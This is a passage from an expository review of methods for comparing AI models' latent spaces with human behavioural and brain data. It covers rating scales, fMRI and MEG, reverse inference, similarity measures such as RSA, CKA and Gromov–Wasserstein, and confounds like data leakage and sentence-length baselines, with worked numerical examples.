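These ratings cover events and feelings that are hard to photograph, and everyone knows in advance what each number means. But they can't reveal a dimension that nobody thought to include. Zheng and colleagues add that people find some attributes hard to judge on such a scale, and that the ratings don't show which attributes influence behaviour. When people are asked to list properties themselves, they can leave out ones they know. Hardly anyone would mention, for example, that a tomato can be thrown.

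Direct similarity judgements avoid the constraints of rating scales and may not need language, as *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) notes, but they have their own problems. The two methods sometimes agree. In *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* (2026), distances from ratings of five material properties correlated at 0.81 with distances from similarity judgements.

Someone who rates the word "funeral" as very unpleasant is reporting what they know about funerals and may feel calm while doing so. A latent space that matches such ratings therefore matches what people know about emotions rather than what they feel.

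### Brain recordings

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates activity to within a few millimetres but blurs it over several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of neural activity from outside the head. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but locates them less precisely.

For the THINGS data, Hebart and colleagues scanned three people with fMRI while they viewed 8,740 images of 720 objects, and recorded four others with MEG while they viewed 22,448 images of all 1,854 objects. Each person attended 12 sessions and wore a custom-made cast to keep their head still. They looked at a fixed point and only had to report occasional artificial images, which the team made unrecognisable by blending two codes of an image generator.

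In the fMRI data, activity in the early visual cortex was best for telling individual images apart, with accuracy for pairs of images reaching 80% in two participants (chance is 50%). Activity in higher visual areas was best for telling kinds of object apart, and it also matched the odd-one-out judgements most closely. In the MEG data, the match with those judgements began 80 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, and information about whether the object was alive peaked at about 180 milliseconds. A researcher who chooses a brain region or a moment therefore also chooses which aspect of seeing to compare with the model.

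Electrodes placed on or in the brain record a strong signal with fine spatial detail and timing. *Brain-to-text* (2015) used such recordings to decode spoken phrases. But the electrodes require surgery, so the participants are usually patients. Their medical needs determine where the electrodes go, which leaves most of the brain unrecorded.

Brain data are not necessarily a better stand-in for the mind than behaviour. Peterson et al. (2018) cite evidence that similarity judgements contain detail missing from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Different kinds of human data may also agree only weakly. For the 320 nouns, Bavaresco and Fernández report a correlation of 0.27 between distances based on ratings of the 48 attributes and distances based on fMRI responses in brain areas associated with meaning, averaged over 36 people. A model that reproduced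 the ratings perfectly would therefore correlate with these brain data at only 0.27.

### Reverse inference

Activity in a brain region is a poor stand-in for fear if many other states also activate that region, even if it is often active when people are afraid. In that case, a model's vectors could predict the activity without tracking fear. Inferring a mental process such as fear from brain activity is called reverse inference.

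Bayes' theorem shows how much the activity tells us. If F stands for fear and A for activity in the region, then

P(F | A) = P(A | F) P(F) / [P(A | F) P(F) + P(A | not F) P(not F)].

Suppose that 20% of the people in an experiment are afraid, and that a brain region is active in 80% of those who are afraid and 40% of those who are calm. Among 100 people, the region is active in 16 who are afraid and 32 who are calm, so the probability that a person with an active region is afraid is 16/48, or 33%. This is higher than the initial 20%, but the person is still probably calm. If the region were active in only 5% of calm people, the probability would be 16/20, or 80%. Inferring fear from the activity therefore depends on how selective the region is, which an experiment that scans only frightened people can't measure.

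Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), made this calculation with real data. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area, a region long associated with language.

| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8% of the others. If the probability of language processing was 50% beforehand, activity in the region raises it to 69%. The odds increase by a factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. More than half of the active cases in the table came from studies that were not about language. A smaller cube, 4 millimetres wide, was more selective and increased the odds by a factor of 4.5.

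These figures depend on the database's broad labels, such as "language" or "attention", which Poldrack considered too coarse for the processes psychologists care about. *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023) describes another well-known case, in which many papers treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of cognitive conflict until researchers found that effort without conflict also activates the region. The paper rejects the conclusion that all reverse inference is invalid, and Poldrack takes a similar position. He suggests looking at networks of regions, which may be more selective than single regions, and adding behavioural evidence that makes the process more likely in the first place.

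Poldrack also notes that any observable measure can have several causes, so the problem isn't limited to brain scans. A long pause in someone's speech might mean they are moving to a distant idea, searching for a word or getting tired.

### States that change while the stimulus stays the same

A person's measured response to a photograph depends on the photograph, their state at the time, and measurement noise. Researchers usually average over repeated viewings or many people, which preserves the effect of the photograph and shrinks the other two. The average can include a typical emotional reaction, since a picture of a snake may frighten almost everyone, but it loses the differences between viewings.

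The noise ceiling does not reveal this loss, because researchers estimate it from how much responses to the same item vary, and a change of mood or attention between two viewings counts as noise. A model can therefore reach the ceiling without containing any information about mood or attention. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that a language model's vectors for captions predict fMRI responses to the scenes the captions describe, which is evidence about what people see in a scene regardless of their mood.

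To study states that vary independently of the stimulus, researchers need data from people who are recalling, imagining or thinking. *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), a review, cites an earlier study that used brain imaging to predict which objects people had dreamt of. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, went further and produced whole descriptions. He recorded people's brain activity with fMRI while they watched videos, used a language model to turn captions of the videos into vectors, and fitted linear formulas that predict these vectors from the brain activity. To describe new activity, his method predicts a vector from it, then repeatedly replaces words in a candidate text until the text's vector is close to the predicted one.

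The resulting descriptions accurately captured what people were watching, even when the method left out the brain's language network. The method also produced descriptions of videos that people were only recalling, so the information had to come from memory. The search for words always returns some description, so a description is evidence only if it fits the recalled video better than it fits other videos. A better fit supports the decoding claim for the content of a memory, but leaves open whether similar formulas could decode a person's mood or beliefs.

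Free narration can also stand in for a cognitive state, and collecting it requires no scanner. Nour and colleagues developed a method called VECTOR and applied it to 1,100 participants who retold Cinderella or described a daily routine. The instruction stays fixed while the person's thoughts move through the story, so the changing state is the event they have in mind. Everyone tells roughly the same story, so researchers have something close to a correct answer to check against. The classifiers that assign each utterance to an event were right more than 80% of the time, against about 10% by chance. Compared with the original latent space, the space of event probabilities made different people's paths more alike and their movement from beginning to end steadier. The paths had many small steps and a few large jumps, which Nour and colleagues compare to William James's description of thought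 as "flights and perchings".

Most of these results describe the words, though, and the state of mind behind them has to be inferred. For example, classifiers trained on Cinderella could detect the forward order of events in daily routines, and vice versa, which Nour and colleagues interpret as a sign of abstract knowledge about time. But the forward order also appeared in 10,000 stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is evidently a property of stories and can't by itself be evidence of a human cognitive state. The pauses between utterances are better evidence, although they are open to the ambiguity that Poldrack describes. Narration also misses anything that people think but don't say.

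Studying mood, attention or belief requires a different design. For example, researchers could show people the same photographs after a frightening film and after a dull one, and measure how each person's responses change. The model's vectors for the photographs would be the same in both conditions, so it would need another input that reflects the person's state, such as what they say about the photographs or a recording of their brain activity.

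### Whether people share one space

Comparing a latent space with "the human space" assumes that a single human space exists. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, tested part of this assumption with 63 people, 100 photographs of everyday scenes and a one-sentence caption for each. Participants dragged the photographs around a circle on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and did the same with the captions in another session at least a week apart. A caption of about six words can leave out most of what a photograph shows, so the two arrangements could easily have differed.

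After averaging over all participants, the distances between photographs and the distances between captions correlated at 0.78. Between individuals, the average correlation was only 0.16. These figures are compatible because averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to each person. If any two individual maps correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of n maps correlate at

nr / [1 + (n − 1)r],

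which is 0.92 for r = 0.16 and n = 63. A high correlation between averages is therefore possible even when individuals agree very little. The observed 0.78 is somewhat lower than 0.92, as we would expect if people agree better about photographs alone, or captions alone, than across the two. Simkova and colleagues also suspect that judgements of photographs retain visual detail that the captions omit.

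The overlap between the two sets of judgements is real, however, since both predicted fMRI responses in eight other people who had viewed the photographs. The peak correlations were 0.36 for judgements of photographs and 0.35 for judgements of captions. Caption judgements from people who had not yet seen the photographs in the experiment also predicted these responses, so memory of the pictures can't explain the result.

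The scenes may have made agreement easier, because the set was designed to be as varied in meaning as possible. An animal outdoors is obviously different from a room, whether you see the pictures or read the captions. A hundred photographs of kitchens would be a harder test, because their differences are more likely to be details that a short caption leaves out.

The correlation between individuals may be low because people organise the scenes differently or because each person places them inconsistently. Only repeated judgements by the same person can distinguish between these explanations, as they did for the odd-one-out task. Until researchers have such data, a match with the average map supports a claim about what people have in common, but doesn't show how well the latent space fits any one person.

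## Choosing a measure of similarity

A model may represent a photograph with 512 coordinates, while the human data for it consist of 66 dimensions or the responses of several thousand points in the brain. No coordinate in one set obviously corresponds to a coordinate in the other. Measures of similarity deal with this by ignoring some differences, such as the direction of the axes or the overall size of the numbers. The claims that a high score can support depend on which differences the measure ignores.

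*Mind over metrics*, an article by the neuroscientist Alex Williams in The Transmitter, cites a review that found well over 30 similarity measures in use. Many are closely related, and four items are enough to show how the main types differ. Suppose people judge how different a dog, a cat, a car and a truck are from one another, and we compare their judgements with the distances between these items in a model's latent space.

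| Pair | Human distance | Model distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 |
| Car and truck | 1 | 3 |
| Any animal and any vehicle (four pairs) | 4 | 3.5 |

People judge the car and the truck to be as alike as the two animals, but the model places the car almost as far from the truck as from the dog. Whether a measure of similarity needs to detect this mismatch depends on its purpose.

### Comparing distances

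Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two columns of distances:

RSA = corr(D_X, D_Y),

where D_X lists the model's distances for all pairs of items and D_Y lists the human distances for the same pairs. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six here. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that such a table characterises a brain region or a model by the distinctions it emphasises, which makes it possible to compare brains, behaviour and models that have no units in common.

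Both lists in the example have an average of 3. Subtracting it leaves (−2, −2, 1, 1, 1, 1) for people and (−2, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the model. Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the distances, is 6/√(12 × 5) = 0.77. Spearman's correlation uses only their ranks. It is 0.98, because the distance between the vehicles is still the second smallest in the model, though only slightly smaller than the other four.

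RSA lets the researcher choose both the distance between items and the correlation used to compare the tables of distances, so two RSA scores may not be comparable. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) defines the distance between two items as one minus the correlation of their vectors, then compares the tables with Pearson's correlation. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) uses cosine distances for its models and compares the tables with Spearman's correlation.

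Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from dot products instead of distances. Let X be a table with one row for each item's vector in the model, and Y the same for the human data, after subtracting each column's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define the linear version as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction adds up the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. They show that this equals the agreement between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two tables of dot products between items. The bottom cancels the overall scale, so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

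To calculate it for the example, we need coordinates. Let the first axis separate animals from vehicles, the second the dog from the cat, and the third the car from the truck. These positions reproduce the distances in the table:

| Item | Human coordinates | Model coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1.97, 0.5, 0) | (1.56, 0.5, 0) |
| Cat | (1.97, −0.5, 0) | (1.56, −0.5, 0) |
| Car | (−1.97, 0, 0.5) | (−1.56, 0, 1.5) |
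| Truck | (−1.97, 0, −0.5) | (−1.56, 0, −1.5) |

CKA is 153.6/(15.52 × 10.75) = 0.92. This is higher than the Pearson correlation of 0.77 because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the items vary most, and in both sets of points the items vary most between animals and vehicles. A related method, Procrustes analysis, rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. It also gives 0.92, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

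Rotating a latent space doesn't change any of these scores, as long as the distance used in RSA doesn't depend on the axes. Doubling every coordinate doesn't change them either, because the normalisation in CKA and the correlation in RSA cancel the common factor, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains. Stretching a single axis does change the scores, and Kornblith and colleagues think it should. Representations in networks trained from different random starts tend to vary most along similar directions, so they think the relative amount of variation along each direction carries information.

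Williams points out that RSA and CKA become formally equivalent if RSA includes a step that centres the data. In their usual forms, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), they roughly agree when the match is nearly perfect but can diverge when it is not. CKA can also approach 1 for unrelated systems when the space has far more dimensions than there are items. Unrelated vectors in such a space are nearly at right angles, so every item is about equally unlike every other, and the two systems have almost the same table of dot products. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses a version of CKA that corrects for this bias.

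### Comparing neighbours

Some claims concern only which items belong together. For these, a researcher can list each item's k nearest neighbours in both systems and count how many the lists share. The measure, known as mutual nearest neighbours, comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, write it as

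S = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

where N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of neighbours of item i in the two systems.

With k = 1, the example scores a perfect 1, because for both people and the model, the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat and the car's is the truck. The score would stay at 1 if the model placed the car and the truck 0.1 or 3.4 apart, or moved both vehicles a thousand times further from the animals. The score therefore supports only claims about which items form small groups, because it doesn't measure how those groups are arranged.

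Two unrelated systems share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average. This baseline is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 items but 33% in the example, so a raw score is hard to interpret without it. Researchers usually estimate the baseline by shuffling the items.

You and colleagues also devised a version that takes distances into account. It first divides each system's distances by a typical large distance (the 90th percentile), then gives each shared neighbour a weight of

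w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where a smaller τ demands closer agreement. In the example, dividing by 4 for people and 3.5 for the model gives the dog and cat a weight of 0.88 at τ = 1, and the car and truck 0.29. The score drops from 1 to 0.58. At τ = 0.01 it is practically zero. When You and colleagues applied this to pairs of vision and language models, the models agreed on neighbours well above chance, but the agreement weakened substantially as the demand on distances became stricter. A shared set of neighbours is thus poor evidence for shared distances in practice as well as in principle.

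### Fitting a linear map

An encoding model predicts the human data from the model's vectors. The usual version is a ridge regression, which finds the weights B that minimise

‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖².

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. The researcher chooses the penalty's strength, λ, by testing which value gives the best predictions. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) describes the standard procedure for brain recordings. Researchers fit the weights on some images, predict each neuron's response to the remaining images, and take the median correlation between predicted and actual responses.

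Without the penalty, a linear map makes the example match perfectly. It multiplies the animal–vehicle axis by 1.26, leaves the dog–cat axis alone and divides the car–truck axis by 3. This rescaling removes the one clear disagreement between people and the model from the comparison.

This perfect fit isn't evidence of even a partial match. A linear map plus a shift can carry any four points that don't lie in one plane onto any other four, so the fit would be just as good if the model had swapped the cat and the truck. More generally, Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map gives the same score to all sets of vectors with at least as many independent dimensions as there are items. Latent spaces often have thousands of dimensions and experiments often have a few hundred items, so an encoding model has to predict items that weren't used to fit it.

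The penalty also limits the map's flexibility, though unevenly. With λ = 1, the three multipliers in the example shrink from 1.26, 1 and 0.33 to 1.14, 0.33 and 0.27. The multiplier for the dog–cat axis shrinks the most proportionally because the model's vectors vary least along that axis. The fitted distance between dog and cat falls from 1 to 0.33, yet the map still explains 98% of the variance because nearly all of the variance comes from the difference between animals and vehicles. So rotating the model's space doesn't affect the result of ridge regression, but stretching it can, and the score can be high even when there are large errors in fine distinctions.

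Accurate regression predictions for new items support the decoding claim. According to Williams, regression tests whether one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, whereas RSA and CKA test whether both organise it in the same way. Regression also has a direction, and models can predict brain data better than brain data can predict models.

None of these measures tests whether individual axes match, because all of them give the same score after a rotation. To test this, a researcher can pair each axis of one system with one axis of the other and average the correlations within pairs. The axes in the example score 1, since correlation ignores the scale of each axis. If we rotate the model's first two axes by 45 degrees, which changes no distance, the score falls to 0.73. This measure is therefore sensitive to rotation but not to stretching along the axes, the opposite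 of RSA.

A more flexible measure usually misses more differences. Every rotation is a linear map, so a measure that allows all linear maps misses every difference that a rotation could explain, and others too. But some measures can't be ranked by flexibility. Mutual nearest neighbours ignores how far apart items are, yet it can detect a change that a measure allowing all linear maps would miss, because stretching an axis can give an item new neighbours.

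### Matching without labels

All the comparisons so far take for granted that the model's dog corresponds to the human dog. A stricter test removes the labels and asks whether the distances alone reveal which item is which. The method is called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

summed over all i, j, k and l. Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in one system, D′ₖₗ is the distance between k and l in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which the method matches i to k. A matching is costly if it pairs two close items with two distant ones. Afterwards, the researcher restores the labels and counts how many items the method matched to themselves.

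There are 24 ways to match the four items one to one. For eight of them, the squared differences between corresponding distances add up to 5, and for the other 16 they add up to 23. The eight best matchings all keep the dog and cat together as a pair, and likewise the car and truck. But half of them match the animals to the vehicles, and on average only one item in four is matched to itself, which is no better than chance. The human distances are symmetrical and so don't distinguish the animals from the vehicles, which is why the test needs a larger and less regular set of items.

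In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used similarity ratings for pairs of 93 colours, given by 426 people with typical colour vision. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from the colours' hex codes, and added two standard systems of colour coordinates, RGB and LAB, as simple baselines. A random matching would get about 1% of the colours right.

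| Compared with people with typical colour vision | RSA (Spearman) | Colours matched to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB scores almost as high as GPT-4 on RSA but is near chance on matching, where GPT-3.5 does better. A correlation of 0.71 can evidently arise from the broad arrangement of colours, without the detail needed to identify each one. However, Kawakita and colleagues compared people with the models' answers, because they had no access to GPT-4's vectors. The 91.4% is a striking result about what GPT-4 can report, but it doesn't show how GPT-4's latent space arranges colours.

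*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used vectors to compare 27 image models with the odd-one-out judgements of the 1,854 THINGS objects. RSA gave most of the trained models similar scores. Those trained on labels and most of those trained on images alone scored around 0.4, and CLIP models scored around 0.5. Matching objects without using their labels separated the models sharply. The best CLIP models matched about 20% of objects to themselves, against 0.05% by chance, and put about half in the right category. Models trained on images alone did no better than chance.

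A low matching rate is harder to interpret than a high one because the search can get stuck in a poor solution. Takahashi and colleagues therefore ran it 500 times for each model. In the solution that best met the search's own objective, several CLIP models were at chance too. Most models trained with labels or captions reached about 10% only when the team picked the run with the most correct matches, which requires knowing the answers. The models still beat random matchings selected the same way, but with this selection the method no longer matches items from structure alone.

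Comparisons between two kinds of human data can fail the test as well. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared people's visual judgements of materials with their verbal descriptions, and found that the two matched by broad category but not item by item. A mismatch between items can therefore coexist with a real correspondence at a coarser level, so anyone claiming a correspondence should specify the level.

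### The case for flexibility

Flexible measures can hide differences, but under the strictest measure almost nothing would count as similar to a brain, including other brains. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that the estimated number of neurons in the neocortex can differ between people by up to a factor of two, and that the number of identifiable brain areas also varies. No one-to-one pairing of neurons can exist between such brains, so it makes no sense to require one between a brain and a model.

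A second reason for fitting is that brain recordings are incomplete. Electrodes pick up a small sample of neurons, and each point in an fMRI scan blends the activity of many, so a different sample from the same brain would give different axes and somewhat different distances. A third reason is that a model may contain the right features in the wrong proportions. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that fitting improved the match between image networks and a high-level visual area of the human brain by 124%. Reweighting could not have supplied features that the networks lacked. However, a claim about a model's distances is partly a claim about the proportions of its features, and after fitting, very different networks all predicted the area well.

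Thobani and colleagues propose limiting flexibility by using the strictest kind of map that still predicts one individual's brain responses accurately from another's. Such a map should make the same brain area look similar across individuals while keeping different areas distinguishable. They tested several kinds of map on fMRI responses to 1,000 images in seven visual areas. Ridge regression did best on both criteria. Soft matching, which pairs individual units but allows for different numbers of them, did worst at separating areas because it found little similarity between the same area in two people.

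A map can also be too flexible. In a simulated population of networks, a seven-layer neural network mapped one network's responses onto another's about as accurately as a much more constrained map did, but it made different layers look more alike. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends the most constrained map that suits the scientific question.

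These arguments justify ridge regression for comparing models with fMRI data. They apply much less to similarity judgements, which already consist of comparisons between items and don't depend on which neurons an electrode recorded. The arguments also justify mapping in both directions, as we would between two people. Thobani and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained so that units with similar responses lie near each other, as they do in the visual cortex. This network was barely distinguishable from ordinary ones when they predicted the brain from the models, but it ranked clearly first when they predicted the models from the brain, probably because this direction exposes features that the other models have and the brain lacks.

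### How much the measure changes the ranking

Flexible measures often give different models nearly the same score. Han and colleagues used linear regression to compare many image networks with recordings from macaque visual cortex. In three of the four areas, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.023, although the networks had very different designs. Such small gaps are easy to reverse. When the networks were compared with another network instead of a brain, so that the right answer was known, regression sometimes favoured the wrong design where CKA picked the right one. Avitan and Golan found a similar problem with human choices.

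Measures can also contradict one another. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared recordings from monkeys with recurrent networks trained on tasks. Which networks came closest to the data depended on the measure, and so did whether they came closer than altered copies of the recordings. Averaging over measures doesn't resolve such disagreements. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to primate brains and behaviour, averages its component scores, but *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) found that other ways of combining them can lead to different conclusions.

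The choice of measure doesn't always matter. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) mapped where brain activity in people viewing scenes matches that of other people and of models. Switching from Pearson's to Spearman's correlation left the map of agreement between people almost unchanged (r = 0.99). Switching to CKA changed it moderately (r = 0.91), mainly by raising the scores of one higher visual region and lowering those of early visual areas. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) applied ridge regression to 19 language models and fMRI data from six people reading 243 sentences, then applied CKA and Gromov–Wasserstein to the best-matching model. The match worsened on all three measures when Parra removed the models' information about word order. A large effect like this is likely to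 hold when the measure changes, but a small difference between two good models often won't.

Khaous and Wisniewski tested how closely RSA, CKA and Procrustes analysis agree, using a case where the correct arrangement is known. Vowels have an established layout defined by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which software can extract from a recording without any of the models under test. They scored 27 representations of speech, from trained speech models to untrained networks, against this layout in 15 languages. The three measures ranked the representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. But much of this agreement came from the easy contrast between trained and untrained systems. Without the untrained controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and in English alone the correlation between RSA and Procrustes fell to 0.64.

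The choice of items mattered more than the measure. On English vowels, trained speech models scored about 0.05 higher than simple descriptions of the sound spectrum. Two researchers who each picked five of the 28 English vowel categories at random would report leads that differed by 0.15 on average, nearly three times the lead. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest systems by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by 0.03, so a coarse set of items makes poor models look better. The effect may be smaller or larger for photographs or stories, where nobody has an independent map to check against. In the four-item example, the whole disagreement comes from one pair, and replacing the truck with a bus could remove it.

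Williams advises reporting several measures, since each captures a different aspect of similarity, but researchers should still state in advance which one will decide the claim. The table below lists suitable measures for each of the five grades of correspondence.

| Claim | Suitable measure | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Ridge encoding model, scored on new items | Whether similar states have nearby vectors, and how much else the model contains |
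| Grouping | Mutual nearest neighbours, compared with chance | How far apart the items and groups are |
| Distances | RSA or CKA; Gromov–Wasserstein if the claim extends to single items | Which axes the systems use, and whether both merely follow some simpler property of the stimuli |
| Dimensions | One-to-one matching of axes | Whether matching axes have the same relative importance, and whether the model uses them |
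| Causal role | None of these; requires changing the vectors | |

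## Ruling out simpler explanations of a good score

A language model's vectors might predict a reader's brain activity because both reflect what the text means, or only because both change with sentence length. The prediction score can be equally high in either case. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher lists other factors that could have produced the score, builds a simple baseline from those factors, and counts only what the model adds to that baseline.

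With encoding models, this takes three regressions: one on the baseline, one on the model's vectors, and one on both together. The researcher scores each regression on new items by the share of variance it explains,

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the training average),

which is negative if the predictions are worse than the guess. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, then calculate how much of the model's success the baseline accounts for:

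Ω = 1 − (R² of both − R² of the baseline) / (R² of the model).

Suppose the model alone explains 4% of the variance, the baseline 3%, and both together 5%. The model adds two percentage points to the baseline, which is half of the four it explains alone, so Ω is 50%.

If longer sentences also tend to express more complicated thoughts, brain activity that rises with length may reflect that complexity instead. A high Ω therefore means that the data can't separate the model from the baseline, but it doesn't show that the baseline is the true cause.

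### Neighbouring moments in both training and test data

Testing on new items only helps if they are sufficiently separate from the training items. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If sentences 1 and 3 of a passage are in the training data and sentence 2 is in the test data, a regression can predict the response to sentence 2 from the responses to its neighbours. This works even if the vectors only indicate which sentences were neighbours, and a language model's vectors do indicate this because consecutive sentences share a topic.

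*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this leak can raise a score. It reanalyses an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model, OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT2-XL, accounted for all the variance that noise left explainable in one dataset. But the study used shuffled splits, which can put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test data.

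Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about language. It gives each sentence a vector with a 1 in that sentence's own column and 0 everywhere else, and a filter then blurs the 1 into the columns of neighbouring sentences from the same passage. In a passage of four sentences, the second might get (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0) in that passage's columns. Neighbouring sentences therefore get similar vectors, while sentences from different passages share no nonzero columns.

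With shuffled splits, this baseline did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. In the largest dataset, where ten people read short passages during fMRI, it accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained. With contiguous splits, which keep each passage entirely in either the training data or the test data, the baseline scored zero, as its design guarantees. GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

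The leak raises some scores more than others. With shuffled splits, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL matched the passage data best, whereas with contiguous splits the middle layers did. The two patterns had a correlation between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the team combined the vectors of a sentence's tokens. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, and had taken this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. With contiguous splits, this relationship disappeared among models that use context. It held only when the comparison included static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context.

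The way researchers turn a sentence into a single vector can also favour one kind of model. Unidirectional models such as GPT2-XL compute each token's vector only from that token and earlier ones, while bidirectional models also use later ones. When Hadidi and colleagues used the last token's vector, unidirectional models significantly outperformed bidirectional ones in 51% of comparisons on the passage data. When they averaged or summed the vectors of all tokens, the figure was less than 10%.

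### Sentence length, position and word rate

Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT2-XL predicted brain activity surprisingly well even before training, with random weights. They suggested that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, might itself make a model's computations more like the brain's.

Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the untrained model's score on the passage data. They built a baseline that describes each sentence with five numbers, four for its position in the passage and one for its word count. This baseline accounted for 98% of what the untrained model explained in one experiment and 100% in the other.

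They also explain how a network with random weights can represent these properties. Inside each layer, a function turns values centred on zero into values with a positive average. When researchers sum the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, these positive averages add up, so longer sentences get larger totals. GPT2-XL also adds a vector for each token's position in the text. These vectors are random before training, but each position always gets the same one, so the third sentences of two passages get similar vectors whatever they are about.

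Hadidi and colleagues extended the test to all three datasets, using a baseline of position and word rate (the number of words in each sentence or two-second scan). This baseline accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained model explained in every dataset, and adding the untrained model didn't significantly improve the predictions anywhere in the brain regions they studied. These data therefore no longer support the argument that the architecture is brain-like.

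Brain activity that tracks a word's position may still reflect a real cognitive process. In one of the datasets, five people with electrodes on the brain read eight-word sentences, and activity at many electrodes rose from word to word. The researchers who first reported this rise attributed it to the construction of the sentence's meaning. But a baseline that counts words would capture the rise whether or not they are right, so a model's ability to predict it is poor evidence that the model carries out the same process.

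### Word meaning without context

*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) compared trained and untrained versions of GPT-2, BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network), and found that training improved the match to brain data for all three. The next step is to find out what the models gained from training.

Feghhi and colleagues added features to their baseline one kind at a time and calculated Ω for the trained GPT2-XL. The first experiment used 96 passages and the second 72.

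| Baseline | Ω, first experiment | Ω, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39% | 61% |
| Adding static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Adding separate vectors for each sense of a word | 86% | 92% |
| Adding sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Static vectors represent the word "mouse" the same way whether the mouse is on a desk or in a field, yet they account for much of the score that position and length don't explain. This result is compatible with the claim that the latent space reflects what individual words mean to a reader, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that the space reflects how readers combine words into a thought.

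Even the evidence about word meaning is uncertain here. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate alone account for about 55% of what static vectors explain in the passage data, and over 80% of what vectors for sentence structure explain. They conclude that this dataset can't separate such features well, so using a different model wouldn't solve the problem. Researchers would need texts in which length, position and meaning vary independently.

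The data also limit the criticism. GPT2-XL has 1,600 coordinates per layer, and each experiment had only a few hundred sentences, so a regression on those coordinates may overfit, which would make the model look worse than a baseline of five numbers. For the third dataset, in which five people listened to stories, Hadidi and colleagues report an Ω of nearly 100%. But GPT2-XL explained almost nothing there, so the formula for Ω divides by a number close to zero, which they acknowledge makes the figure unstable.

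*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a larger dataset, with fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* (49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French). Each version lasts over an hour and a half and is divided into nine runs. The researchers always tested on a complete run that they hadn't used for fitting. They compared a multilingual version of BERT, which computes a word's vector from the whole sentence, with FastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In all three languages, FastText predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT.

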